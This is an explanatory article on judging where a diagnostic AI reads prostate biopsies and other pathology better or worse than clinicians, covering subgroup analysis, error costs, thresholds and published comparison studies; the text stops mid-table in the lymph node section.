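# Learning where a diagnostic AI outperforms the clinician and where it does worse

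## Why the better reader can differ from case to case

A diagnostic AI is software that takes medical data, often an image, and returns a finding, such as "suspicious for cancer", a grade or a probability. Radiologists, dermatologists and pathologists use such systems, and in most settings a clinician still reviews the output and signs the report. That clinician needs to know more than the software's average performance, because an AI can outperform a specialist across a thousand cases and still do worse than the same specialist on one kind of judgment or one group of patients. The prostate biopsy is a convenient example because one specimen requires several judgments, and software now exists for most of them.

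### From the needle to the treatment decision

A urologist uses a needle to take thin cores of tissue from the prostate, typically 12 to 18 per case. The laboratory fixes the tissue, cuts it into thin sections and stains them with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine dyes of pathology. In digital laboratories, a scanner then turns each glass slide into a large image that the pathologist reads on a screen. Reporting a case takes from 20 minutes to more than an hour, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026).

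The pathologist begins by searching for malignant glands, and software can run the same search. Paige Prostate, a commercial system, labels each slide suspicious or not suspicious and puts a crosshair on the most suspicious spot. Browning, Colling and colleagues studied the system at three English hospitals (*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, 2026).

When a gland remains doubtful on H&E alone, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry (IHC), a stain that uses antibodies to color one chosen protein. The stain costs money and delays the report. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* that benign prostate glands have a rim of basal cells and cancer almost always loses it, so missing basal cells strongly suggest malignancy. Their AI estimates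 the probability of cancer for each slide, and they propose that it recommend IHC whenever that probability exceeds 1%. If the gland is still doubtful after IHC, the pathologist may report atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a finding that is suspicious but falls short of a cancer diagnosis. Paige Prostate has no separate category for ASAP.

After finding cancer, the pathologist grades it. *Pathogenesis-Guided Biomarker Assessment* describes three patterns: well-formed glands (pattern 3), fused or poorly formed glands (pattern 4), and sheets of cells, single cells or dead tissue (pattern 5). The Gleason score is the sum of the two most common patterns in the specimen, and it converts to a Grade Group from 1 to 5. A tumor scored 3+4 is Grade Group 2, while one scored 4+3, where pattern 4 predominates, is Grade Group 3. Guidelines also call for reporting tumor length, percentage of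 tissue involved, nerve invasion and the share of pattern 4 in every core, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*. Paige Prostate provides a suggested grade, colored overlays for each Gleason pattern, and the tumor's length and percentage. A separate module flags nerve invasion.

Pathologists, urologists and oncologists then meet to decide whether to offer treatment or active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and holding off treatment. A difference of one grade can change what they offer. In one case from Browning and colleagues, the pathologist assigned Grade Group 3, the AI's output was 2, a second pathologist agreed with 2, and the final report listed Grade Group 2. The man could then choose surveillance, which the team would not have offered at Grade Group 3. AI is also used to inform the treatment decision directly. Imaging Technology News' *CorePlus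 Integrates Prostate Cancer Risk Stratification Tool into Digital Pathology Diagnostic Workflow* (2026) describes a Puerto Rican laboratory's adoption of the ArteraAI Prostate Test, which sorts men with localized cancer by risk to help guide treatment.

### How to score a reader

Detecting cancer and grading it are different tasks, and one system can be good at the first and mediocre at the second. Saraf and colleagues had an AI and 11 unaided pathologists read the same 150 slides. Two specialists in urological pathology had also read every slide, without seeing the other answers, and had settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreed diagnosis was the reference standard, which researchers treat as the truth when they score the readers.

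By that standard, 109 of the 150 slides held cancer, a prevalence of 73%. In a group with fewer cancers, a larger share of the same software's alarms would be false. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, which was 109 of 109 for the AI and 107 of 109 for the majority vote of the pathologists. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader calls negative, which was 38 of 41 for the AI and 39 of 41 for the pathologists. These differences of one or two slides are too small to show which reader is better. The AI was much less accurate at grading. Its Grade Group matched the reference on only 57 of the 109 cancers, and 47 of the 52 mismatched grades were too high. Pathologists also disagree about grades. Saraf and colleagues cite an earlier review of 96 biopsies in which full agreement was 72%.

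A reference standard can be wrong, in which case a correct reader is marked wrong. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) counted five serious errors by their main model on 337 slides. In each case, the model disagreed with two pathologists about whether the slide was benign or showed cancer of at least Grade Group 2. A third pathologist then reread those slides without knowing the earlier answers, and by that reading four of the five no longer counted as errors. This reading was also provisional, because the third pathologist would have wanted immunohistochemistry (IHC) on every slide in the review.

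Reliance is how far the clinician's final answer follows the AI's output; in the case that moved from Grade Group 3 to 2, the final report followed it completely. The error boundary separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that takes a case and the AI's answer and returns true if the answer is correct and false if it is not. The AI's decision boundary, by contrast, separates the cases it labels cancer from those it labels benign. In the slides of Saraf and colleagues, all three benign slides that the AI labeled malignant had folded tissue or a staining flaw, so these defects seem to mark part of the error boundary. If the AI got other folded slides right, Bansal and colleagues would call the boundary stochastic, meaning that the features a person can notice do not cleanly separate successes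 from failures.

There is a limit to how precisely anyone can know where the AI outperforms the clinician and where it does worse. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that, on a yes-or-no question, anyone who knows the AI's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the true answer. A pathologist who could spot every error a cancer detector made would therefore already have the diagnosis. Clinicians can realistically learn only how often the AI errs in recognizable kinds of case, and how that compares with their own record.

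### Why people and software make different mistakes

A slide can be easy for a pathologist and hard for a model, so the clinician's own sense of difficulty is not a reliable guide to where the AI will fail. Blilie and colleagues tested their model only on slides for which the original pathologists had needed IHC, and gave it the H&E image alone. At the Norwegian hospital in the study, the model correctly classified 96 of 105 cancers and 120 of 129 benign slides at its default threshold. Across all three laboratories it missed 22 cancers. Most were tiny low-grade spots that two reviewing pathologists also found doubtful, but three were high-grade cancers that both reviewers recognized easily, even though crushed and folded tissue partly obscured them. Lowering the threshold to 1% caught all 22 cancers but produced more false alarms, so the misses depended on the software's setting.

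Training data explains some of the mismatch. The developers of the system that Saraf and colleagues tested had 137,309 marked regions of Gleason pattern 3 to train on but only 6,839 of inflammation, and the AI sometimes classified dense inflammation as high-grade tumor. They had also deliberately labeled ASAP as pattern 3 because they preferred false alarms to missed cancers. It is harder to predict which gaps in the data will matter, and a new population is not necessarily a weak spot. Muhammad Ali and colleagues tested models trained on Swedish and Norwegian biopsies on samples from 185 patients from the Kurdistan region of Iraq. The best-performing model reached a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 94.5% against the first pathologist, and the models agreed with pathologists on grade about as well as pathologists agreed with one another. The team had cut fresh sections and scanned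 them in Sweden, however, which probably avoided some of the problems that worn local slides would have caused.

The pathologist may also have information that the image lacks. The models in the Iraqi study received only the slide, whereas a pathologist can read the referral, look up earlier biopsies or phone the urologist. *Non-conventional histologies of prostate cancer* treats clinical context as part of an accurate diagnosis, alongside the tissue's appearance and selective IHC. That context includes earlier treatment. Browning and colleagues record a few cancers that pathologists left ungraded because of hormone therapy or brachytherapy (radiation from inside the gland).

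Fatigue affects only the human reader, but the evidence on how much is mixed and comes mostly from radiology. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift, but it also gives major discrepancy rates for X-rays, ultrasound and CT of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. In the emergency department described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, supervisors corrected reports no more often at night, perhaps because the night shift was quieter and the hospital enforced rest. For pathologists, *Decision Fatigue in Dermatopathology* warns that long runs of similar skin biopsies can lead a tired reader to overdiagnose or underdiagnose borderline lesions. Software can, however, repeat the same mistake on every slide with the same flaw, whereas a tired pathologist's errors are more scattered.

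Rare diseases are hard for both AI models and pathologists. One of the cancers that the model of Blilie and colleagues missed was probably ductal adenocarcinoma, which makes up about 0.17% of prostate cancers and which the developers had not specifically trained the model to detect. Pathologists do not reliably report uncommon types either. *Non-conventional histologies of prostate cancer* cites a survey in which fewer than half of centers reported the full list of them. However, an AI can sometimes detect diseases it was not trained on. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, summarizes a study whose best model detected gut cancers outside its training with high accuracy but missed some subtler changes.

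### What an average can hide

Suppose a hospital has the true diagnosis for 1,000 biopsies and splits them by a feature known before anyone reads the slide, such as earlier hormone treatment. A set of patients or specimens defined this way is called a subgroup. The counts below are invented.

| Subgroup | Biopsies | AI correct | Pathologist correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier hormone treatment | 900 | 855 (95%) | 828 (92%) |
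| Earlier hormone treatment | 100 | 80 (80%) | 90 (90%) |
| All biopsies | 1,000 | 935 (93.5%) | 918 (91.8%) |

The AI is more accurate overall because nine in ten biopsies come from the group where it is stronger. Among the treated men, it makes twice as many errors as the pathologist. A hospital that always followed the AI would get 935 answers right, while one that followed the AI for untreated men and the pathologist for treated men would get 855 + 90 = 945. Counting correct answers also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, though they seldom are.

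### The clinician's learning problem

The hospital in the table knew the correct answer for every case. A working pathologist has far fewer cases and seldom finds out which readings were right. The consultants whom Browning and colleagues surveyed before their study each reported on 11 to 30 prostate biopsies a month. A pathologist who read 20 a month, in the table's proportions, would see 24 biopsies from hormone-treated men in a year. The AI would be wrong on about five of them and the pathologist on two or three. Those 24 biopsies would be the whole year's evidence on one subgroup, and hormone treatment is only one of many features. Five yes-or-no features would split the year's 240 biopsies into 32 groups averaging seven or eight, and in each group the AI might do well at detection and badly at grading.

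Most of those errors would also go unnoticed. The best check on the grade is the whole prostate, which a pathologist can examine only if a surgeon removes it. *Gleason Pattern 4 Burden and Adverse Pathology in ISUP Grade Group 2* (Trilla, 2026) reports on 127 men who had surgery after a Grade Group 2 biopsy, 27 of whom turned out to have Grade Group 3 or higher. Even those 27 biopsies were not necessarily misread, since the needle may have missed the worst area. Men who choose surveillance keep their prostates, and a benign report may lead to no further test, so the cases that do get checked are an unrepresentative sample.

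When the AI and the clinician disagree, the disagreement is easy to notice, but it takes a further test to show who was wrong. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) shows one core that the AI scored 3+4 and the pathologist called benign, and another that the pathologist scored 4+3 and the AI called benign. When both readers make the same mistake, no disagreement prompts a second look. Bansal and colleagues study an easier situation, in which every decision brings an immediate reward or penalty and users gradually learn where the AI fails. Diagnostic work rarely provides such feedback.

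A clinician with a wrong picture of the AI's error boundary can trust the AI when it is wrong or distrust it when it is right, as Bansal and colleagues explain. Slides from Saraf and colleagues show how each mistake could happen. The AI assigned Grade Group 5 to a benign slide with a tissue fold, and a pathologist who accepted that grade would diagnose an aggressive cancer that wasn't on the slide. The AI also flagged two small low-grade cancers that the 11-pathologist vote missed, and a pathologist who dismissed either alert would wrongly report that slide as benign.

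Some pressures make the first mistake more likely. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, describes automation complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system less and less closely, and automation bias, in which people lean on the machine, more so under time pressure. Telling clinicians to be more skeptical across the board would lead them to overrule more of the AI's good calls along with the bad ones. Having the AI give reasons is not a sure remedy either. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that explanations can also raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations. They suggest that research aim for "appropriate trust", which means relying on the AI only when its advice deserves it. To do that, the pathologist needs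 to know for which types of task and in which subgroups the AI is the better reader.

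## Choosing what to compare and what counts as better

Before comparing an AI's readings with their own, a pathologist has to decide which cases to group together, which readers to compare, and how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Each choice can change which reader is judged better. Making these choices before collecting any cases is safer, because someone who has already seen the results can often find a grouping or weighting that favors the reader they prefer.

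### Dividing the cases

Each task type needs its own score and its own unit of counting. If a reader misses cancer in one core of a prostate biopsy but finds it in another, the man is still diagnosed, so the miss is an error only if the hospital counts by core rather than by patient. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the average human reader's sensitivity was 87.5% by breast and 83.2% by lesion, while the AI's was 88.7% and 87.5%. Only counting by lesion catches the error when a reader flags the right breast but marks the wrong spot in it.

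Grading has five possible answers, but treatment may depend on a single boundary, such as the one between Grade Groups 2 and 3. Asking only whether a tumor is Grade Group 3 or higher turns grading into a yes-or-no question, so sensitivity and specificity can be measured at that boundary.

Subgroups should be defined by what the pathologist knows when deciding how much weight to give the AI's answer, such as age, earlier hormone treatment and scanner model, and not by the tumor's own features. Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, sorted 97 malignant lesions by subtype, grade and biomarkers to see whether their AI did worse on any group. This grouping can help explain an AI's failures, but a radiologist looking at a new scan doesn't yet know which group the lesion belongs to.

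When one label covers several kinds of case, good results on the common kind can hide poor results on a rarer one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification. The paper examines a chest X-ray model that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who reviewed the model's misses noticed that many of those patients had no chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients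 whom doctors had already treated and hid the model's worse performance on untreated patients, who were in more danger.

Very fine groups, on the other hand, contain too few cases to measure precisely. The same researchers examined a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the model's true sensitivity for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 96%. The gap between the overall and subtle-fracture figures was wide enough to detect, but a gap of three or four points would not have been.

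Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden groups. An expert can list and label the groups in advance, but will catch only the ones that come to mind. A reviewer can look through the errors for patterns, which is how the chest drains were found, but may miss a rare pattern. Software can cluster images by the features the model extracts. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. On a set of limb X-rays, the clusters barely separated the groups. The hospital's own records are the usual starting point, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that splitting results by recorded attributes cannot reveal failures caused by image characteristics nobody recorded.

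A reasonable compromise is to name a few groups in advance, each with a reason to expect a difference, and to review the errors afterward to find others. Any group found this way needs testing on fresh cases, because the difference may be due to chance. If a hospital tests 20 groups in which the AI and the clinician are equally good, on average one will still show a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

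### Choosing the readers

There are three possible contestants: the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the clinician with the AI. Each pairing informs a different decision.

| Comparison | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone and clinician with AI | Whether to use the software at all |
| Clinician alone and AI alone | Whose answer to favor when they differ, and for which cases |
| AI alone and clinician with AI | Whether the clinician's review improves on the AI's answers |

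*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares a human alone, a human with AI and the AI alone, though in bail hearings rather than medicine. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk-scoring system's recommendation in a randomly selected subset of hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it, but the judge's error rate did not measurably change. The system alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Measuring only how often the judge followed the recommendations could have made the system's influence look like a benefit.

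Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the right baseline for a clinician with AI is whichever of the two does better alone. In the previous section's invented hospital, the AI got 935 of 1,000 biopsies right and the pathologist got 918. If the pathologist got 928 right with the AI's help, the software would have improved the pathologist's work, but the hospital would have done better by following the AI every time. Guo and colleagues also define an upper benchmark, the result of choosing between the two answers as well as the available information allows. If hormone treatment were the only useful clue, the benchmark would be 945, only 10 more than the AI gets right alone.

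To measure how well clinicians perform with AI, the hospital has to show them the AI's output. Shen and colleagues instead averaged each radiologist's score with the AI's, which raised specificity from 80.7% to 88.0% at the same sensitivity. Their abstract describes this as radiologists working "with the help of the AI", but no radiologist had seen the AI's output. The average shows that the radiologists' and the AI's scores contain complementary information, but a radiologist who saw the AI's output might use it well or badly. The clinicians' unaided readings should also resemble ordinary practice. The radiologists in this study had the images, the patient's age and the technologist's notes, but no medical records or earlier scans.

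The average reader in a published study may not represent a particular clinician well. When Shen and colleagues set their AI to match the average sensitivity of ten radiologists, its specificity was 85.6%. The radiologists' specificity averaged 80.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a radiologist one standard deviation above average had about the same specificity as the AI. A majority vote, like that of the 11 pathologists who read Saraf and colleagues' slides, is often more accurate than any one of its members, because the others can outvote one reader's mistake.

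Averaging can also make a group of readers look worse than they are. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, distinguish "over-callers", who need less evidence before they report an abnormality, from "under-callers", who need more. For example, two equally skilled radiologists might be an over-caller with 96% sensitivity and 75% specificity and an under-caller with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Their average sensitivity is 88% and their average specificity is 85%. Yet either radiologist might reach 92% sensitivity at 85% specificity by adopting a standard between the two, because each further relaxation of the standard tends to catch fewer extra cancers. An AI with the same skill, using that intermediate standard, would then seem to beat the average reader by four percentage points of sensitivity.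 It is better to compare the AI with the clinician who will use it, even though one person's cases accumulate slowly.

### Pricing the errors

If one reader is both more sensitive and more specific, that reader is better at any price. Often, though, the more sensitive reader also raises more false alarms, and the choice depends on what each error costs. Let p be the prevalence, M the cost of a miss (compared with finding the disease) and F the cost of a false alarm (compared with correctly calling the case healthy). A reader's expected cost per case is:

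p × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × F

The false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. Moving from the less sensitive reader to the more sensitive one saves p × (difference in sensitivity) × M and adds (1 − p) × (difference in false-positive rate) × F. The move is worthwhile when the saving is larger than the added cost. Dividing both by F and by p × (difference in sensitivity) gives the rule:

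M / F > ((1 − p) / p) × (difference in false-positive rate / difference in sensitivity)

Suppose a clinician has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, and an AI has 97% and 88%. The AI's sensitivity is 3 points higher and its false-positive rate is 7 points higher, so the last fraction is 7/3. The table shows what would happen in 2,000 biopsies at two levels of prevalence.

| | 30% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
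|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 600 | 100 |
| Benign biopsies | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Cancers missed: clinician, AI | 36, 18 | 6, 3 |
| False alarms: clinician, AI | 70, 168 | 95, 228 |
| Extra false alarms for each miss avoided | 98 / 18 = 5.4 | 133 / 3 = 44 |

At 30% prevalence, the AI is better if a miss is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 5% prevalence, a miss has to be more than about 44 times as bad. A hospital that considers a miss 20 times as bad should prefer the AI at 30% prevalence and the clinician at 5%, even though each reader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. With that weighting, the two readers do equally well at a prevalence of about 10%. Counting every error equally would favor the clinician in both groups.

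The rule follows from a measure in *Interpreting diagnostic accuracy studies for patient care* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2012). To compare two tests, the measure adds the difference in sensitivity to the difference in specificity, after multiplying the latter by (1 − p)/p, where p is prevalence, and by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Setting the sum to zero gives the break-even point, the number of false alarms that must be as bad as one miss for the tests to be equally good. The paper compares two blood markers for pancreatic cancer at 33% prevalence, CA 19-9 (83% sensitive, 81% specific) and CA 242 (74% and 91%). Their break-even point is about 2.2 false alarms per miss. The paper assumes that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, so CA 19-9 is clearly better.

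Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, show that modest changes in prevalence can change which test is best. They compare four hypothetical tests and treat one missed cancer as being as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. At 20% prevalence, the best test is 99% sensitive and 47% specific. At 12.5%, the best is 90% sensitive and 60% specific, and at 9%, it is 60% sensitive and 90% specific.

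The rule must use the prevalence among the clinic's own patients, because researchers often add extra cancers to a test set. In the set that Shen and colleagues gave their radiologists, 7.1% of breasts had cancer, compared with 1.6% in the larger set it was drawn from. Using 7.1% instead of 1.6% would make the break-even value almost five times too low. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups, for example when one group's cancers are smaller, so the hospital should measure them separately for each group where it has enough cases.

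### Whose prices?

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy by asking how many men a urologist would biopsy to find one high-grade prostate cancer. An answer of ten means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Their example urologist would accept ten, but can imagine reasonable answers from five to twenty, which correspond to weights from 4 to 19.

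These trade-offs apply to deciding whether to take a biopsy, which is a different decision from how to read one. A false alarm that leads only to IHC does far less harm than one that reaches the signed report, which could lead to unnecessary surgery. An AI that raises many false alarms might therefore be useful for prompting a second look but unfit to report alone.

Patients and clinicians also weigh the same errors differently. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered 75 patients and 50 professionals a choice between two CT scans for bowel cancer screening, one of which found more disease but raised more false alarms. The median professional would accept 1,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer. The median patient would accept 4,250, the highest number offered. For polyps, the medians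 were 6 for professionals and 22 for patients. In an earlier study of detection software, Halligan and colleagues had consulted clinicians and counted one missed polyp as equal to three false alarms. They later found that the ratio was far higher, so they had underestimated the software's benefit.

The analyst can vary the number of false alarms treated as equal to one miss and see whether the better system changes. Vickers and colleagues give this answer to the objection that a comparison resting on such a number is arbitrary. In the worked example, people who choose numbers from 10 to 30 don't need to agree, because all of them should prefer the AI at 30% prevalence and the clinician at 5%. If their numbers ranged from 3 to 50, the comparison would not show which system they should all prefer in either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues make a similar check statistically, by working out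 the relative weights of the two errors at which the data rule out one system being better than another.

Vickers and colleagues also think that investigators can choose the range without involving patients directly, as long as the range allows for differences in patients' preferences. This seems optimistic, at least for screening, because Boone and colleagues found that the median patient gave a missed cancer more than three times as much weight as the median professional did.

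### Setting the AI's threshold

The AI in the worked example has 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity at one threshold. Most diagnostic AIs produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. If the score is an accurate probability of disease, the threshold should depend on the harm of a miss (M) relative to the harm of a false alarm (F). Calling a case positive is worthwhile when probability × M exceeds (1 − probability) × F, or equivalently when the probability exceeds F / (M + F). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

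But scores are not always accurate probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested a model for ovarian tumors on 894 women and found that 23% more of them had cancer than the model had predicted. When a missed cancer counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold that minimized the total harm from errors was 6%.

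Many researchers instead choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important. At prevalence p, it counts one miss as being as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms, which is 19 at 5% prevalence and 2.3 at 30%, whatever the patients or clinicians think.

A threshold can also behave differently on another machine or in another hospital. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that a single threshold, chosen by the Youden index, flagged 5.0% of cases from Philips machines and 23.5% from Siemens machines. Of the 16 screen-detected cancers the AI missed, 12 came from the Philips machines, although the drop in detection rate on those machines was not statistically significant. In *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of pancreatic cysts on MRI,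 the researchers chose thresholds to give at least 90% specificity. At one outside center, a model's specificity was 92.4%, but its sensitivity was only 12.5%. Its accuracy was still 85.6% because most patients there did not have the condition. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) describes a local correction that resets the threshold on a random sample of the hospital's own slides and measures performance on the rest.

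The result of a comparison can depend on the AI's threshold. In the mammography study that counted both breasts and lesions, there was no clear difference in sensitivity between the AI at the developer's setting and the average human reader. When the researchers lowered the threshold until the AI's specificity matched the humans', its sensitivity by lesion was 90.9%, against their 83.2%. Matching specificity means that only the misses differ, so there is no need to weigh misses against false alarms. But it shows only whether the AI could be better at some setting, and a clinician who cannot change the installed threshold needs the result at that threshold.

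AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that no clinic would use. In a comparison by Mallett and colleagues, the marker CA 19-9 has an AUC of 0.86 and CA 125 has an AUC of 0.70. When they leave out the part of the curve above 80% sensitivity, where a clinic would have too many false alarms to handle, CA 125 scores higher, at 0.27 to 0.15. A clinician who reports cases as cancer or benign also works at a single threshold, so there is no clinician AUC to compare directly with the AI's.

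Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC as a measure of how well a model separates diseased from healthy cases, and recommend reporting it. They add that a high AUC alone does not make a model useful, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no patient would then reach a 10% threshold.

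## What studies show for different diagnostic tasks

In most published comparisons, an AI and a group of clinicians read the same archived slides or scans. Researchers can gather many cancer cases quickly from an archive, but the clinicians read outside their normal routine, often with less information about the patient. Alwahaibi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy*, reviewed work from 2015 to 2026 and found that many systems had been tested only retrospectively, often at a single center. Exceptions include the live-biopsy study by Browning and colleagues and randomized trials of whole workflows in breast screening. For most other tasks, results from archived cases give clinicians their best first guess about where an AI will be stronger.

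### Detecting prostate cancer

The higher sensitivity of Saraf and colleagues' AI depends on two cancers that the pathologists' majority vote missed, both small areas of Gleason pattern 3. The specialists who set the reference standard diagnosed them from H&E alone, without IHC, the usual test for confirming such a diagnosis. If IHC had shown both areas to be benign, neither the AI nor the majority vote would have missed any cancer, and the AI would have had five false alarms to the pathologists' two.

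The mix of cancers probably made detection easier than it is in many clinics. Of the 109 cancers, 38 were Grade Group 5 and only four were Grade Group 1. The tumors readers overlook tend to be small and low-grade, and the test set had too few of these to show much about how either reader would handle biopsies from men with early disease. All the slides also came from one model of scanner.

Other detection systems have scored in a similar range. Saraf and colleagues list three earlier results: 90.1% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity for Pantanowitz and colleagues (2020), 97.4% and 94.8% for Raciti and colleagues (2023), and 96.6% and 96.7% for Santa-Rosario and colleagues (2024). These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each team used its own slides and threshold. They do suggest that several systems are good at detecting cancer on prostate slides.

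### Grading prostate cancer

Researchers usually summarize grading with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Because grades have an order, many studies use the quadratically weighted version:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two readers' grades) / (average squared difference if their grades were paired at random)

Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A three-grade error counts nine times as much as a one-grade error.

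Saraf and colleagues' AI had a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.87, but only 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally. The first figure is high because most of the AI's errors were off by a single grade, but many of them crossed the boundary between Grade Groups 2 and 3. The reference standard put 28 slides in Grade Group 1 or 2, and the AI assigned 21 of them to Grade Group 3 or higher. It assigned only three Grade Group 3 slides to Grade Group 2. If a pathologist had adopted the AI's grades, many men would therefore have lost the option of surveillance.

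The AI called 16 of the 24 Grade Group 2 slides Grade Group 3. In seven of the 16, it had mistaken small areas of pattern 3 for pattern 4. Many of the slides held little tumor, so misreading a few glands was enough to make pattern 4 seem predominant. On the others, the AI had mistaken staining flaws, folds or air bubbles for pattern 4.

The best-known test of how an AI affects pathologists' own grading is *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020). Eleven pathologists and three trainees from eight countries first graded 100 biopsies unaided. At least three months later, they graded the same biopsies, mixed with 60 new ones, while viewing a copy of each on which the AI had colored the Gleason patterns. Three specialists in urological pathology had agreed on the reference grades.

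On the 100 repeated biopsies, the panel's median kappa rose from 0.799 unaided to 0.872 with the AI, while the AI alone scored 0.854. Nine of the ten readers who had scored below the AI unaided improved, but none of the four who had scored above it did. No reader's kappa fell by more than 0.013. Most of the pathologists with more than 15 years' experience scored about the same in both rounds. Only two of the 14 readers thought the AI had raised their scores.

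Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI had no effect. Readers who score low in one round partly through bad luck will tend to score higher in the next, and those who were lucky will tend to score lower. The assisted round also always came second, so practice may have contributed. Bulten and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 of the readers on 87 biopsies from another laboratory. With AI assistance, the readers' median agreement with a panel of international specialists rose from 0.733 to 0.786, compared with 0.748 for the AI alone, and all but one reader improved. This result makes a real benefit more likely, although the assisted round again came last.

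### Noticing uncommon diseases in gut biopsies

Developers can train an AI to recognize common diseases from thousands of examples, but they may have only a handful of examples of each rare one. Dippel and colleagues (2024), whose work Cheng summarizes, tried to address this problem in *AI-based anomaly detection for clinical-grade histopathological diagnostics*. In their stomach and colon biopsies, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and the remaining 10% included 56 diseases. They trained models only on the common findings and had them flag tissue that looked unlike any of these.

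The best model separated uncommon from common findings with an AUC of 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the colon. It caught many cancers but missed some subtler changes. The model only flags tissue as unusual, so the pathologist still has to identify the disease. The AUCs measure the AI alone, so they show that software can help with rare diseases, but not that it detects more of them than a pathologist does.

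### Finding cancer in lymph nodes

After surgery for stomach cancer, a pathologist checks the removed lymph nodes for spread. *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of an AI for this task at a Taiwanese hospital, where an operation yielded about 38 nodes on average. The study is several years old, but unlike most comparisons, it separates the nodes pathologists find easy from those they disagree on.

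Four pathologists and the AI each classified 1,156 nodes. The pathologists all agreed on 1,108, and their shared classification became the reference standard. For the other 48, the laboratory added IHC and the most experienced pathologist made the final judgment. The published counts imply the following numbers of correct answers.

| Reader | Agreed nodes (1,108) | Disputed nodes (48) | All nodes (1,156) |
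|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,076 | 36 | 1,112 |
| Most experienced pathologist | 1,108 | 40 | 1,148 |
| Pathologist 1 | 1,108 | 30 | 1,138 |
| Pathologist 2 | 1,108 | 28 | 1,136 |
| Pathologist 3 | 1,108 | 26 | 1,134 |

The AI had the lowest total but did better than three of the four pathologists on the disputed nodes. Neither result is quite fair. The pathologists could not be wrong on the agreed nodes, because their shared answer was defined as correct, and the highest scorer on the disputed nodes had also decided the answers. With only 48 disputed nodes, the difference between 36 and 30 correct could also be chance.

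A pathologist working alone doesn't know which nodes colleagues would dispute. To use the finding, a laboratory would need a second reader or some other sign that a node is difficult.

Huang and colleagues then had six pathologists read 80 slides with and without the AI, two to three weeks apart. The AI's help had different effects on different kinds of slide:

| Slides | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
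|---|---|---|---|
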